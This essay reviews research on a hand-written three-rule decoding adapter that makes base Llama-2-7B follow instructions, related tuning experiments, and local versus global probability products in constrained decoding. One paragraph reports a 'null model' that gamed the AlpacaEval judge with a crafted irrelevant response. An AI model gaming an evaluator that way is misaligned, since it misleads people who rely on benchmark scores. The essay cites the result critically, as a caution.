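The opponent was trained five times with different random seeds. The adapter needs no training and greedy decoding is deterministic, so a single set of 805 responses was compared with those from all five versions of the opponent. Greedy decoding also makes the test stricter, because a good response that sampling would produce only occasionally doesn't count.

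### Win rates with and without each rule

The three rules together raised the win rate about tenfold:

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Win rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.4% | 0.14 |
| All three rules | 24.4% | 0.40 |
| Without the EOS rule | 10.4% | 0.30 |
| Without the repetition rule | 14.3% | 0.58 |
| Without the fixed scores | 16.3% | 0.25 |

As a rough scale, Hewitt and colleagues say that typical base-model output scores in the low single digits and models with reasonable responses score above about 10%. On this scale the adapter clearly follows instructions, but the judge still preferred the tuned model about three times out of four.

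Removing one rule lowers the win rate by 14.0, 10.1 or 8.1 percentage points, depending on the rule. These losses add up to 32.2 points, more than the 22.0 points that all the rules together gain over the base model, so the rules depend on one another. A well-timed ending helps little if the response consists of chat markers, and a response with a good first sentence is still poor if hundreds of tokens of repetition follow. Hewitt and colleagues did not test any rule on its own, so their results don't show how much one rule alone would raise the win rate.

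The EOS rule probably matters more than the table suggests. Without it, most responses never stopped, so Hewitt and colleagues cut them off at 512 new tokens. They mention in the notes to their code that the cut-off also improved the win rates, so the 10.4% figure would have been lower without it.

The EOS and repetition rules reached 16.3% without the fixed scores, so much of the gain requires no list of words. The printed code suggests that the repetition rule covered the assistant's marker. If so, it penalised the angle bracket, as the fixed scores would have, which may be one reason why removing those scores hurt performance the least.

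The standard deviations are small, but they only measure how much the result varies between the five opponents, not how much it would vary with a different sample of instructions. If each comparison were a plain win or loss, a win rate near 24% on 805 instructions would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The gain over the base model and the loss from removing any rule are both far larger than that. The difference between 14.3% and 16.3% is not much larger, so it is unclear whether the repetition rule or the set of fixed scores matters more.

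Length control also adds some uncertainty. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression can separate length from quality only if each model gives both longer and shorter responses. If one model's responses are always longer, the correction has to extrapolate to shorter ones. This could affect the version without the EOS rule, where most responses ran to the length limit. The paper on the adapter doesn't report response lengths, so readers cannot check whether it did.

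A more basic concern is that the judge can be fooled. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response, crafted to cheat the judge, to every instruction. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Hewitt and colleagues did not try to cheat the judge, so this is no reason to dismiss their result, but it does show that a high win rate need not mean good answers.

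The adapter gives a bonus to the tokens that start list items, which could plausibly raise the judge's scores without improving the answers. Dubois and colleagues include lists among the superficial features that sway such judges, and length control does not correct for them. Hewitt and colleagues removed the fixed scores only as a group, so nobody knows how much of the 8.1 points comes from the formatting bonuses and how much from the penalties. I expect the penalties to matter more, given how small the bonuses are.

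### Three sample answers

The paper prints three of the adapter's responses, which make the win rate easier to interpret. In one example, a user whose sister wants them to play kickball asks how the game works. The response starts with "Sure!" and says kickball is like baseball, but with feet instead of bats. It explains that the aim is to score runs, then starts over with "the first thing you need to know" and introduces the two teams. The response is a little clumsy, but it would help the user.

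The other two answers are worse. When asked for famous actors who started their careers on Broadway, the model introduces a list of actors but then lists shows and films, including *The Wizard of Oz* and *Oklahoma!*. When asked how US states got their names, it describes the country's size, its population and the arrival of European settlers, but the printed part of the answer doesn't mention the names.

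Hewitt and colleagues call all three answers coherent but consider only the one about kickball really good. They say that they did not pick the examples for quality and that many other responses are more reasonable. In the online summary, they write that the examples "aren't amazing".

All three responses stay on the general subject and read like answers, so the rules fix the form. But none of the rules checks whether a response answers the question. The repetition rule may have made the response about the states worse. If the code penalises words from the instruction, "names" had a score of -1.5 from the start, while words about population and settlers had no penalty. Three examples are too few to tell, and a seven-billion-parameter model can fail to answer the question without this rule.

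### Newer base models

Nobody appears to have published a test of these three rules on a newer base model. The evidence for this adapter is one set of scores on one benchmark, which Hewitt and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B. They used a second base model, OLMo-7B, in their training experiments but report no results for the rules on it.

The rules would need changes before anyone could repeat the test on newer models. The code identifies the 15 tokens by their numbers in Llama 2's vocabulary, and those numbers stand for different tokens in Llama 3. A steep EOS rule might also cut responses short in three newer base models, which Cheng and colleagues found usually stop by themselves under sampling.

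*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), the nearest follow-up on newer base models, trains Llama-3.1-8B, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on responses without the instructions. It uses no hand-written rules.

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the fixed scores. Its method learns one score for every token in the vocabulary and adds the same scores at every step. This improved results on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. But the scores are learned from the model's own graded responses rather than written by hand, and most of the models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could already follow instructions. The experiment therefore shows that fixed scores can be useful on newer models, but leaves open whether they can make a newer base model answer instructions.

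Cohen and colleagues' mathematical analysis helps explain why Hewitt and colleagues needed more than fixed scores. Cohen and colleagues start from a reward for the finished response minus a KL penalty, and derive the ideal score for each token at each step. This score depends on how good the response is likely to be if it continues with that token. Fixed scores can match this ideal exactly only if the differences between the tokens' ideal scores are the same at every step.

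That is roughly true for an angle bracket, which is almost always a bad choice in an ordinary answer, but it is clearly false for the EOS token. The EOS rule reaches a score of +9 at token 150. Applied at the first step, that score would multiply the token's probability by about 8,000. Even with a base probability of 0.0001, EOS would then be more likely than a token with a base probability of 0.5, and the response would be empty.

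## Whether the rules reveal an ability the base model already has

The three rules raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%, although none of them refers to the subject of any instruction. This suggests an argument about the base model itself:

1. With the rules, the base model answers instructions.
2. The rules contain no information about which response fits which instruction.
3. The base model must therefore already contain that information.

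The argument works by elimination. Only the base model and the rules affect the choice of tokens, so if the rules can't explain why a response fits its instruction, the base model must.

Multiplying the distributions preserves the base model's odds between any two tokens with equal rule scores. Suppose the instruction is "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", and the base model gives a 95% probability to a token that starts another request, 4% to one that starts a tiramisu recipe and 1% to one that starts a cake recipe. A rule score of -4 on the token that starts another request cuts its probability to 26%, and the tiramisu recipe becomes the most likely continuation, at 59%. The tiramisu recipe is still four times as likely as the cake recipe, and that preference comes entirely from the base model.

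Hewitt and colleagues wrote the rules to explain a pattern in their training experiments. Those experiments are also evidence that the base model already has the ability, and in some ways they are better evidence than the rules.

### Training on responses without instructions

The instruction-response pairs used in instruction tuning could teach a model which response an instruction calls for. To remove that information, Hewitt and colleagues replaced every instruction in LIMA with an empty string and trained the base model on the 1,030 responses alone, which they call response tuning. They write in their online summary that they had expected a nonsense model.

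The response-tuned Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 43.3% against the instruction-tuned version, where 50% would have meant that leaving out the instructions had not hurt performance. For OLMo-7B, a second base model, response tuning raised the win rate from 4.7% to 43.7%.

Some responses reveal their instruction by restating it in the first sentence. GPT-4 found 99 such responses in LIMA and rewrote them, but OLMo-7B's win rate hardly changed, at 43.3%. The words "user" and "assistant" in the chat markers could also have raised win rates, but replacing them with "A" and "B" lowered Llama-2-7B's only to 41.8%.

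A base model could contain the mapping from instructions to responses and still not use it, if it gives every good response a low probability and something else, such as another request, a higher one. Hewitt and colleagues checked this with a ranking test. They took pairs of instructions and responses from Alpaca, another instruction-tuning dataset, and counted how often a model satisfied

$$p(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction})$$

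where response′ belongs to a different, randomly chosen instruction. Guessing would give 50%. The base Llama-2-7B preferred the right response 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo-7B the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%, so instruction tuning did not improve the ranking in either model.

This test is easy in that a random response is usually about a different subject, so a model can pass by matching subjects without telling a correct answer from a wrong one. It is also hard, because the probability of a whole text shrinks with its length, so a short wrong response can be more probable than a long right one. The result is good evidence that base models connect instructions with responses on the same subject, but weaker evidence that they connect questions with correct answers.

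### Training on one narrow task

Response tuning still shows the model a wide range of good responses. Hewitt and colleagues therefore also trained both base models on single tasks, with instructions included, and tested them on the same general instructions as before:

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Requests for Python code | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
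| Arithmetic word problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes from their titles | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games from the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on four of the five tasks produced models that answer general instructions. When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on poems replied in ordinary prose. The one trained on Python code listed states and the origins of their names, though some origins were wrong. The model trained on arithmetic still tended to end its answers with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did, and it followed their style more closely when an instruction resembled a word problem.

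Training on chess did not make the model answer instructions, and nearly all its output was chess games. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games start in so few ways. The result serves as a control, showing that training on text between chat markers does not always make a model answer instructions.

Single-task tuning still uses instruction-response pairs, so a model could learn from the poems that the text after the assistant's marker should respond to the text before it. Response tuning rules this out but still shows the model what good responses look like. The three rules add to the argument mainly by removing both kinds of help. They contain no pairs and no sample responses, and on Llama-2-7B they did about as well as the best single task.

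### How often the base model already agrees

Researchers can also find out what training adds by comparing a base model with its trained version, token by token. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 requests with greedy decoding. At each position, they looked up how the base model ranked the token the chat version had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

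The tokens the base model ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or parts of refusals, such as "cannot". Facts usually came from the base model. In one example, the key answer was "Chihuahua", which the base model also ranked first.

These percentages overstate how similar the two models' answers are, because at every position the base model was continuing the chat model's text rather than its own. If disagreements were spread evenly, the first would come after four or five tokens, and a 100-token response would contain about 22. Lin and colleagues found that disagreements are more common early in a response, so the base model would probably diverge even sooner.

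Hewitt and colleagues also object that high agreement between the models doesn't show that the difference between them is simple. A weak chess engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it can still be very hard to work out which 5% to change, and how.

Later work partly answers where to make changes. *Nudging* (2024) compared base and trained versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo, and found that their top-ranked tokens differ more often where the base model is uncertain. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) studied four pairs of Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Given the same preceding text, the two versions' top-ranked tokens differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the trained model's top token was nearly always among the base model's top five.

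Akgül and colleagues then let the base model write, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. With greedy decoding that result is guaranteed, because replacing every token that differs yields the trained model's own answer, but they take it as evidence that these few tokens cause the whole gain.

The next, more informative experiment used the trained model's token only where the base model's entropy was above a threshold, so the base model alone determined where to intervene. This changed at most 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained model's accuracy in one model pair, came close in another and clearly improved on the base model in the other two. The base model's uncertainty can therefore locate many of the important token choices, but the replacement tokens still came from the trained model.

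*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, found something similar with sampling. Replacing an average of 38 of the base model's tokens per response, less than 4% of the total, with tokens from a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B raised its accuracy on a mathematics competition from 8% to 25%, the trained model's level. With a second, more strongly trained version, it took about 280 replacements to raise accuracy to 44%. Putting 29 of the base model's tokens into the first trained model's responses erased that model's gain.

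*Sparse but Critical* reports that "the" was among the most frequent tokens at positions where the two models differed strongly, yet the models hardly differed at most occurrences of the word. This is a problem for context-free rules, because a rule that gives "the" one score everywhere would be wrong at nearly every position where the score mattered.

The small percentages also come from reinforcement learning and do not carry over to instruction tuning. *Sparse but Critical* reports much more widespread changes after training the same base model on example answers. In two sample requests from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), reinforcement learning shifted 15 and 14 tokens, while training on example answers shifted 390 and 158.

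The three rules avoid part of the chess problem because they don't have to find the right positions. A penalty on the angle bracket applies at every step but changes the output only where the bracket had a good chance of coming next. Some of the necessary changes are evidently this simple, but the adapter's win rate is consistent with many others being more complicated.

### How well the model has to do

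A win rate of 24.4% against such a modest baseline is only a partial success. The model "answers instructions" in the sense that it usually produces something like an answer, but the claim is much less true if the answer has to be good.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make this precise. The superficial alignment hypothesis, from the paper that introduced LIMA, holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while later training teaches it which format to use with people. Critics object that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which is hard to explain if the model is learning only a format.

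Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the vague terms with the length of a program. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{length}(P) : \operatorname{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The hypothesis is then that many tasks require a long program without the model but only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit. The researchers count the work of Hewitt and colleagues among the evidence for the hypothesis.

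On this definition, the three-rule adapter shows that about 20 lines of Python are enough for a win rate of 24.4%. It doesn't show how long a program would need to be to reach 50%. In experiments with three newer models on mathematics, translation and instruction following, Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached strong results on some tasks with programs of 151 kilobytes or less. But reaching the best performance with a model that had only been pretrained typically required programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After the model was trained further, much shorter programs reached the same performance.

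Whether a base model "already has" an ability is a matter of degree. Very little information seems to be enough to bring out a rough version of instruction following in Llama-2-7B, but a better version may take far more.

### What the rules may have absorbed

Hewitt and colleagues tuned the rules on a separate set of 56 instructions, some of which GPT-4 helped write. The rules may therefore contain information about instructions in general, and certainly contain some about this base model's undesirable tendencies.

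The choice of tokens and scores can't contain much information. Picking one token out of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so the list of 15 tokens takes about 225 bits. The scores add a few bits each, and the whole choice would fit in well under 100 bytes. That is enough to record that Llama-2-7B tends to refuse with sentences containing "I", but far too little to hold suitable responses to 805 test instructions.

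If the repetition rule also covers the words of the instruction, as it appears to in the printed code, the rules' effect does depend on the instruction. But the instruction changes that effect only by making its own words less likely, which doesn't indicate the right answer.

The second premise therefore holds, with a small correction. The rules contain information about what bad responses look like, but practically none about which good response fits which instruction.

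### Where the ability could have come from

Hewitt and colleagues could not rule out that Llama 2's pretraining data included instructions with responses, which developers increasingly add at that stage. They chose OLMo-7B as a second model because its developers had not intentionally included such data. Response tuning and most of the single tasks also worked on OLMo-7B, so those results do not depend on hidden instruction tuning during pretraining. The rules lack this check because they were tested only on Llama-2-7B.

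Even if the Llama 2 base model was trained on instruction data, the conclusion that it already had the ability would still hold. It would be much less surprising, though, because the rules would be revealing an ability that developers had put there on purpose. The ability could also have come from ordinary web text, since forums and textbooks contain many questions followed by answers.

It is also unclear how much "the ability" includes. An ability only to stay on the subject and write in the form of an answer would be enough to pass most of the ranking test, and would also explain the adapter's poor response about the names of US states. The experiments are good evidence for this modest ability, but weaker evidence that the base model reliably links a question to its correct answer.

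### Whether training makes the same change

Even if a simple change makes a base model follow instructions, it may not be the change that training makes. In the online summary, Hewitt and colleagues ask whether single-task tuning teaches a model these rules and answer "Probably not". They call the adapter a "constructive proof" that some simple operations can make a base model follow instructions.

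Recent work on a different simple change gives some idea of what training does instead. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) train a "shift adapter", which has one list of numbers for each layer of the network. The adapter adds each list to its layer's output at every position in the text, using the same numbers for every input.

The fixed scores in the three-rule adapter are also constants, but the program adds them to the logits, so they change the odds between two tokens by the same factor in every context. A constant added inside the network passes through the later layers, which combine it with the text so far, so it can favour different tokens after different questions.

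Gröger and colleagues compared shift adapters with LoRA, a common method that trains a small correction to the weights, whose effect can vary with the input. Across 17 question-answering and classification tasks and 18 models, mean accuracy was 62.0% without adaptation, 74.6% with a shift adapter and 74.5% with LoRA. For the three models without instruction tuning, the figures were 59.2%, 74.8% and 74.3%. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the shift adapter had about 43,000 trained parameters and LoRA had 9.2 million.

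Because the shift is constant, any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the frozen model. The same elimination argument applies to the rules, but it needs more care here because 43,000 numbers can store a fair amount of information. Shift adapters learned up to about 200 entries of an arbitrary lookup table.

Gröger and colleagues therefore test whether the gain extends to cases that were not in the training data. After training on 8 of the 26 keys in a table, shift adapters correctly answered 28% of test prompts with those keys but only 0.1% of prompts with other keys, so they had stored entries rather than uncovered an ability. The gain did extend to new cases for style. On new instructions, shift adapters for traits such as answering in French or like a pirate achieved 83% as much gain with 32 training examples as with 80.

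A constant shift also failed to teach rules that the base model did not already represent. One task was to count the vowels in a list of made-up words and give the remainder when divided by three. Shift adapters scored 36% to 40% on new lists, where guessing would give 33%, and a simple classifier that read the unadapted models' internal values did no better. A larger LoRA reached 55% on one model, so training can add some ability that a constant shift can't bring out.

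Hand-written token rules also seem to differ from LoRA in timing, since they act only while the model writes. In a test on six tasks, LoRA kept 83% of its gain when it was active only while the model read the input, but 12% when it was active only while the model wrote the rest of its answer. There were exceptions, such as the pirate style, which depended mainly on the writing phase on two of the three base models. Still, most of the effect of this kind of training seems to happen before a decoding rule has any effect, which fits the doubts of Hewitt and colleagues.

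Shift adapters also give some direct evidence that these abilities form in pretraining. Gröger and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training, and counted how many of 42 non-Latin writing systems they could get it to answer in. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA worked for 40 to 42 of them and a constant shift for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion, the shift worked for 38 to 41. Running the three rules on the same saved versions would show whether instruction following also becomes easy to bring out at some point in pretraining, or whether the result for Llama-2-7B depends on something specific to that model.

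## Rescaling at every token or over the whole text

All the products so far rescale the probabilities at every token. Hewitt and colleagues call this a local product. A program could instead multiply the probabilities of whole texts and rescale only once, which gives a global product. Local and global products can behave quite differently even with the same base model and rules.

Let $f(w,x) = e^{r(w,x)}$ be the rule factor of token $w$ after the text $x$, and let $F(y)$ be the product of the factors of all the tokens in a finished text $y$, including the EOS token. The global product is

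$$p_{\text{global}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(y)\,F(y)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $p_{\text{base}}(y)\,F(y)$ over every possible finished text. The local product divides at each step by that step's own normaliser, $S(x) = \sum_w p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, f(w,x)$. If $x_t$ is the text before token $t$, a whole text has the probability

$$p_{\text{local}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(y)\,F(y)}{\prod_t S(x_t)}$$

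The numerators are identical. The global product divides every text by the same number, while the local product divides each text by a number of its own. Combining the two formulas gives

$$p_{\text{global}}(y) = p_{\text{local}}(y) \times \frac{\prod_t S(x_t)}{Z}$$

Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, derive the same identity for products of trained models.

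The normaliser at each step is the average rule factor over possible next tokens, weighted by their base-model probabilities. It is low when the base model assigns high probability to penalised tokens. The local product divides by the normaliser at every step, so it does not lower a text's probability for reaching a point where nearly every likely next token is penalised.

### A two-token example

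Suppose a text has two tokens. The first is A or B, each with probability 0.5, and no rule applies to either. One possible second token has a rule factor of 0.1, and the base model gives it a probability of 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B.

The local product leaves A at 0.5, because no rule applies at the first step. The global product also weights each first token by the normaliser of the next step, which is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19 after A and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 0.91 after B. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.095 for A and 0.455 for B, and rescaling these to sum to 1 lowers A's probability to about 17%.

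| Text | Base model | Local product | Global product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, penalised token | 0.45 | 0.237 | 0.082 |
| A, other token | 0.05 | 0.263 | 0.091 |
| B, penalised token | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| B, other token | 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.818 |

The penalised token appears in 24% of texts from the local product and 9% of texts from the global one. A factor of 0.1 should make a token ten times less likely relative to the alternatives. Over whole texts, only the global product does this. It changes the odds of the token appearing from 1:1 to 1:10, while the local product changes them to about 1:3.

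The local product also changes the odds between texts with the same total rule score. Neither "A, other token" nor "B, other token" contains a penalised token, and the base model makes the second text nine times as likely as the first. The global product keeps that ratio, but the local product reduces it to less than two.

Greedy decoding has a similar problem. If the base model gave A a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding would pick A and then avoid the penalised token, whose product of 0.09 is just below the other token's 0.10. The resulting text has a base probability of 5%, although "B, other token" has 44% and breaks no rule either.

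The earlier argument that the product best balances rule scores against closeness to the base model applies to whole texts only if the product is global. In the example, the expected rule score minus the KL divergence is -1.15 for the unchanged base model, -0.88 for the local product and -0.60 for the global one. The local product finds the best balance at each step separately, which does not give the best balance for the whole text. Similarly, if the factors of a text multiply to the likelihood of some evidence, the global product is the Bayesian posterior over texts, but the local product generally isn't.

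In their GPT-2 experiment with the physicist and author prompts, Chan and colleagues scored 200 completions with both the local and global products and found a large difference. The local product gave relatively more probability to bland completions such as "a great guy.", because words like "a" and "my" are plausible openings after either prompt. The global product gave relatively more to "Carl Sagan.", who fits both prompts. As a check, they computed how likely each completion was after "My favorite physicist and author is". This correlated at 0.958 with the global product and 0.090 with the local one. The experiment used one pair of prompts on a small model, so it is weak evidence for how large the gap usually is. Both factors were also language models, whereas hand-written rules don't affect most tokens, so their normalisers often stay close to one and the gap should usually be smaller.

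### How grammar masks distort the distribution

Token bans can cause the same distortion. Many programs force a model to write valid computer code or JSON, a standard format for structured data. At each step, they check which tokens could still lead to a valid text and ban all the others. This ban, often called a grammar mask, is a local product with factors of zero and one.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the rule requires exactly one 1. The valid strings are 001, 010 and 100. The base model makes them equally likely, so the global product gives each a probability of 1/3.

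The mask bans nothing at the first step, so half of all texts start with 1. These can continue only as 100. The other half split evenly between 001 and 010:

| String | Base model | Local product | Global product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The distortion can be much larger. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a valid string of five binary digits is either 00000 or a 1 followed by any four digits. That makes 17 valid strings, and a model that chooses 0 and 1 with equal probability should write each valid string with probability 1/17. With the mask, it writes 00000 half the time, because it starts with 0 half the time and the mask then forces every remaining digit to be 0.

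A mask also doesn't guarantee a valid text within a length limit. Dang and colleagues point out that a model writing JSON can keep opening brackets until it reaches the limit. The mask allows each new bracket because some longer text could close them all.

### Why the three-rule adapter has to be local

These examples may suggest that the global product is always the better target. For the three-rule adapter, however, it would be a disaster.

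Hewitt and colleagues' formula, taken literally, multiplies the base model by the rule distribution, which divides each token's rule factor by the total of all the factors, about 32,000 at the start of a response. This total cancels if we rescale at every token, but not if we rescale over whole texts, because each extra token divides the response's score by about 32,000 again. A response with 100 more tokens than another would have to be about $10^{450}$ times as likely under the base model to end up equally likely. The empty response would therefore get most of the probability. If the base model ended the response at once with a probability of only 0.0001, the empty response would get about three quarters of the probability even if every other response were one token long. Real responses are much longer, so its share would be practically 100%.

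The total also changes as the response grows. By token 200, the EOS token's factor has reached about 163,000, which raises the total to about 195,000. Rescaling would then divide each further ordinary token's factor by about 195,000 instead of 32,000.

One way to avoid this is to use the raw rule factors instead of the rule distribution. A token with a score of zero then has a factor of exactly one, so the rules don't penalize a text just for having more tokens. This change leaves the local product the same but completely changes the global one.

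With rescaling over the whole text, the rule would still favor long responses, although Hewitt and colleagues designed it to end responses. The EOS token's score rises with its position, and in the global product that score applies to the whole response, so a longer response scores higher. The EOS factor would be about 163,000 for a response that ended after 200 tokens, compared with 1 for an empty response.

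The repetition rule would have a stronger effect in the opposite direction, because each reused token subtracts 1.5, while each extra token adds only 0.06 to the EOS score. If 80 of the 200 tokens were repeats, the two rules together would contribute -108, a factor of about $10^{-47}$. In the local product, rescaling cancels the penalty for a reused comma if the base model assigns probability 1 to a comma coming next, but the global product counts the penalty for every reused comma in full. The global product would therefore again favor very short responses, along with odd ones that never use a word twice.

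The adapter's scores thus adjust how likely each token is relative to the others at one step, and they don't measure how good a finished response is. A global product would need different rules, such as one that subtracts a fixed amount for every token beyond the desired length.

### The expected future factor

A local product can match the global one exactly if its factors take the future into account. Loula and colleagues state the condition. For an unfinished text $x$, let the base model complete it in every possible way, and average the total factor of the finished texts:

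$$F^*(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[F(y)\right]$$

This is the expected future factor, except that it also includes the factors of the tokens already in $x$. The local product is exact if the factor of each next token $w$ is $F^*(xw)/F^*(x)$, where $xw$ is $x$ followed by $w$.

In the two-token example, the expected future factor is 0.19 after A, 0.91 after B and 0.55 at the start. The factor for A is 0.19/0.55, or about 0.35, and its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.17, as in the global product. The average of $F^*$ over the possible next tokens is $F^*(x)$, so with these factors the normalisers are always one and no correction is needed.

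For a grammar mask, the expected future factor is the probability that the base model would finish the text validly. In the three-digit example, it is 1/2 after a first 0 and 1/4 after a first 1. This makes a first 0 twice as likely as a first 1, so each of the three valid strings has probability 1/3.

Nobody can average over every continuation of a real text, so programs have to estimate the average or correct for leaving it out.

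*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes an early attempt by Park and colleagues, who called the goal grammar-aligned decoding. Their method, ASAp, first assumes that every prefix will lead to a valid text. When a sample is invalid, ASAp subtracts the probability of the invalid beginning from its estimates and tries again. In the three-digit example, the estimated probability of a valid text after a first 1 starts at 1. It falls to 1/2 after a sample rules out 11, and to the correct 1/4 after another rules out 101.

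ASAp works well if a few errors account for most of the probability of invalid text. If there are many possible errors, it has to discover each one separately. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that the number of errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text, so ASAp becomes about as slow as drawing whole texts and throwing away the invalid ones.

### Correcting the local product with several candidates

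The identity at the start of this section suggests another approach, importance sampling. A program can draw several texts from the local product, weight each by the product of its step normalisers, and pick one at random in proportion to the weights. $Z$ is the same for every text, so the program never has to compute it, and the program has already computed the step normalisers while generating the texts.

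The weakness of importance sampling is that the program finishes every text before comparing any of them. Sequential Monte Carlo compares unfinished texts instead. It starts with a number of empty candidates of equal weight, which researchers call particles, and repeats three steps until all of them have ended:

1. *Extend.* The program adds one token to each unfinished candidate, drawn from the local product.
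2. *Reweight.* It multiplies each candidate's weight by the normaliser of that step.
3. *Resample.* It draws a new set of candidates from the current ones, with chances proportional to their weights, and makes all the weights equal again. Candidates with high weights tend to appear several times in the new set, and those with low weights tend to disappear.

With 1,000 candidates in the two-token example, about 500 start with A and 500 with B. No rule applies at the first step, so the weights stay equal. At the second step, candidates that start with A get a weight of 0.19 and those that start with B get 0.91. Resampling leaves about 173 with A and 827 with B. About 91 of the 1,000 contain the penalised token, which matches the 9% under the global product.

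Resampling reduces variety because it duplicates some candidates. Loula and colleagues therefore resample only if the weights have become very uneven. They measure this by the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, it is 700 out of 1,000, so with a threshold of one third, the program would keep all the candidates and use their weights to choose among them at the end.

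*Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how resampling helps. A program has to place the word "Glasgow" at a fixed position in a sentence, and one candidate reaches that position with the text "The year begins". The model gives "Glasgow" a tiny probability after those words, so the candidate's weight falls sharply and resampling drops it. The computation then goes to candidates in which the word fits. A plain mask would have kept the candidate and continued the sentence from "The year begins Glasgow".

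The result approaches the global product as the number of candidates grows, but it can be far off when there are few. Kurennoy and colleagues analyse another way to use complete texts, the Metropolis–Hastings method. The program keeps one text and compares it with a new draw from the local product. If the new text has a higher weight, it replaces the old one. Otherwise it replaces the old one with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the old. In the two-token example, this method lowers the probability of A from 50% with one text to 30% with two, 22% with three and 19% with four, close to the correct 17%. Importance sampling with two texts lowers it only to 34%.

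Kurennoy and colleagues prove that Metropolis–Hastings is always at least as close to the global product as importance sampling is with the same number of texts. In small problems where they could compute every probability, the first comparison removed roughly 70% to 95% of the initial KL divergence.

Length is a problem for both methods, since neither can return a text that the program never drew. They need on the order of e^D complete texts, where D is the KL divergence between the global and the local product, and D tends to grow with length. In the two-token example, D is 0.233. If a text repeated that choice independently 50 times, D would be 11.65 and the program would need on the order of 100,000 texts. Sequential Monte Carlo should need far fewer in this case, because resampling can remove the worse candidates after every repetition.

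### What the correction adds in practice

Loula and colleagues tested these methods on four tasks: stating the goal of a planning problem in a formal language, writing drug-like molecules in a chemical notation, writing Python code for data analysis, and turning questions into SQL queries. The base model was Llama 3.1 8B for goals and molecules, its instruction-tuned version for SQL, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for Python. Methods with several candidates used ten.

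Besides grammar masks, Loula and colleagues used checks that were too slow to run on every possible next token. For example, a program checked whether each column in a SQL query belonged to the right table. These checks multiply a candidate's weight, as the step normalisers do. The scores below are accuracies, except for the molecules, which a standard formula rates from 0 to 1 on how drug-like they are.

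| Method | Goals | Molecules | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask and weight correction | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Mask and checks | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Mask, checks and weight correction | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| Mask, checks, correction and resampling | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

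The Python task had no grammar mask, because the model already wrote valid Python reliably, so there was no distortion to correct.

The weight correction, which turns the local product into the global one, had a modest effect. Without the checks, it raised the scores for molecules and SQL by about 0.04 each and made no clear difference for goals. With the checks, only the gain for SQL remained. It never significantly lowered scores. Loula and colleagues suggest that the distortion may be milder in these tasks than earlier work found it to be in ordinary prose.

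The checks and the resampling helped much more, but part of that gain came from extra information. The check for goals simulated a plan known to be correct, and the check for Python ran the unfinished program on a test case supplied with the task. A user without a known plan or a test case could not expect the same improvement.

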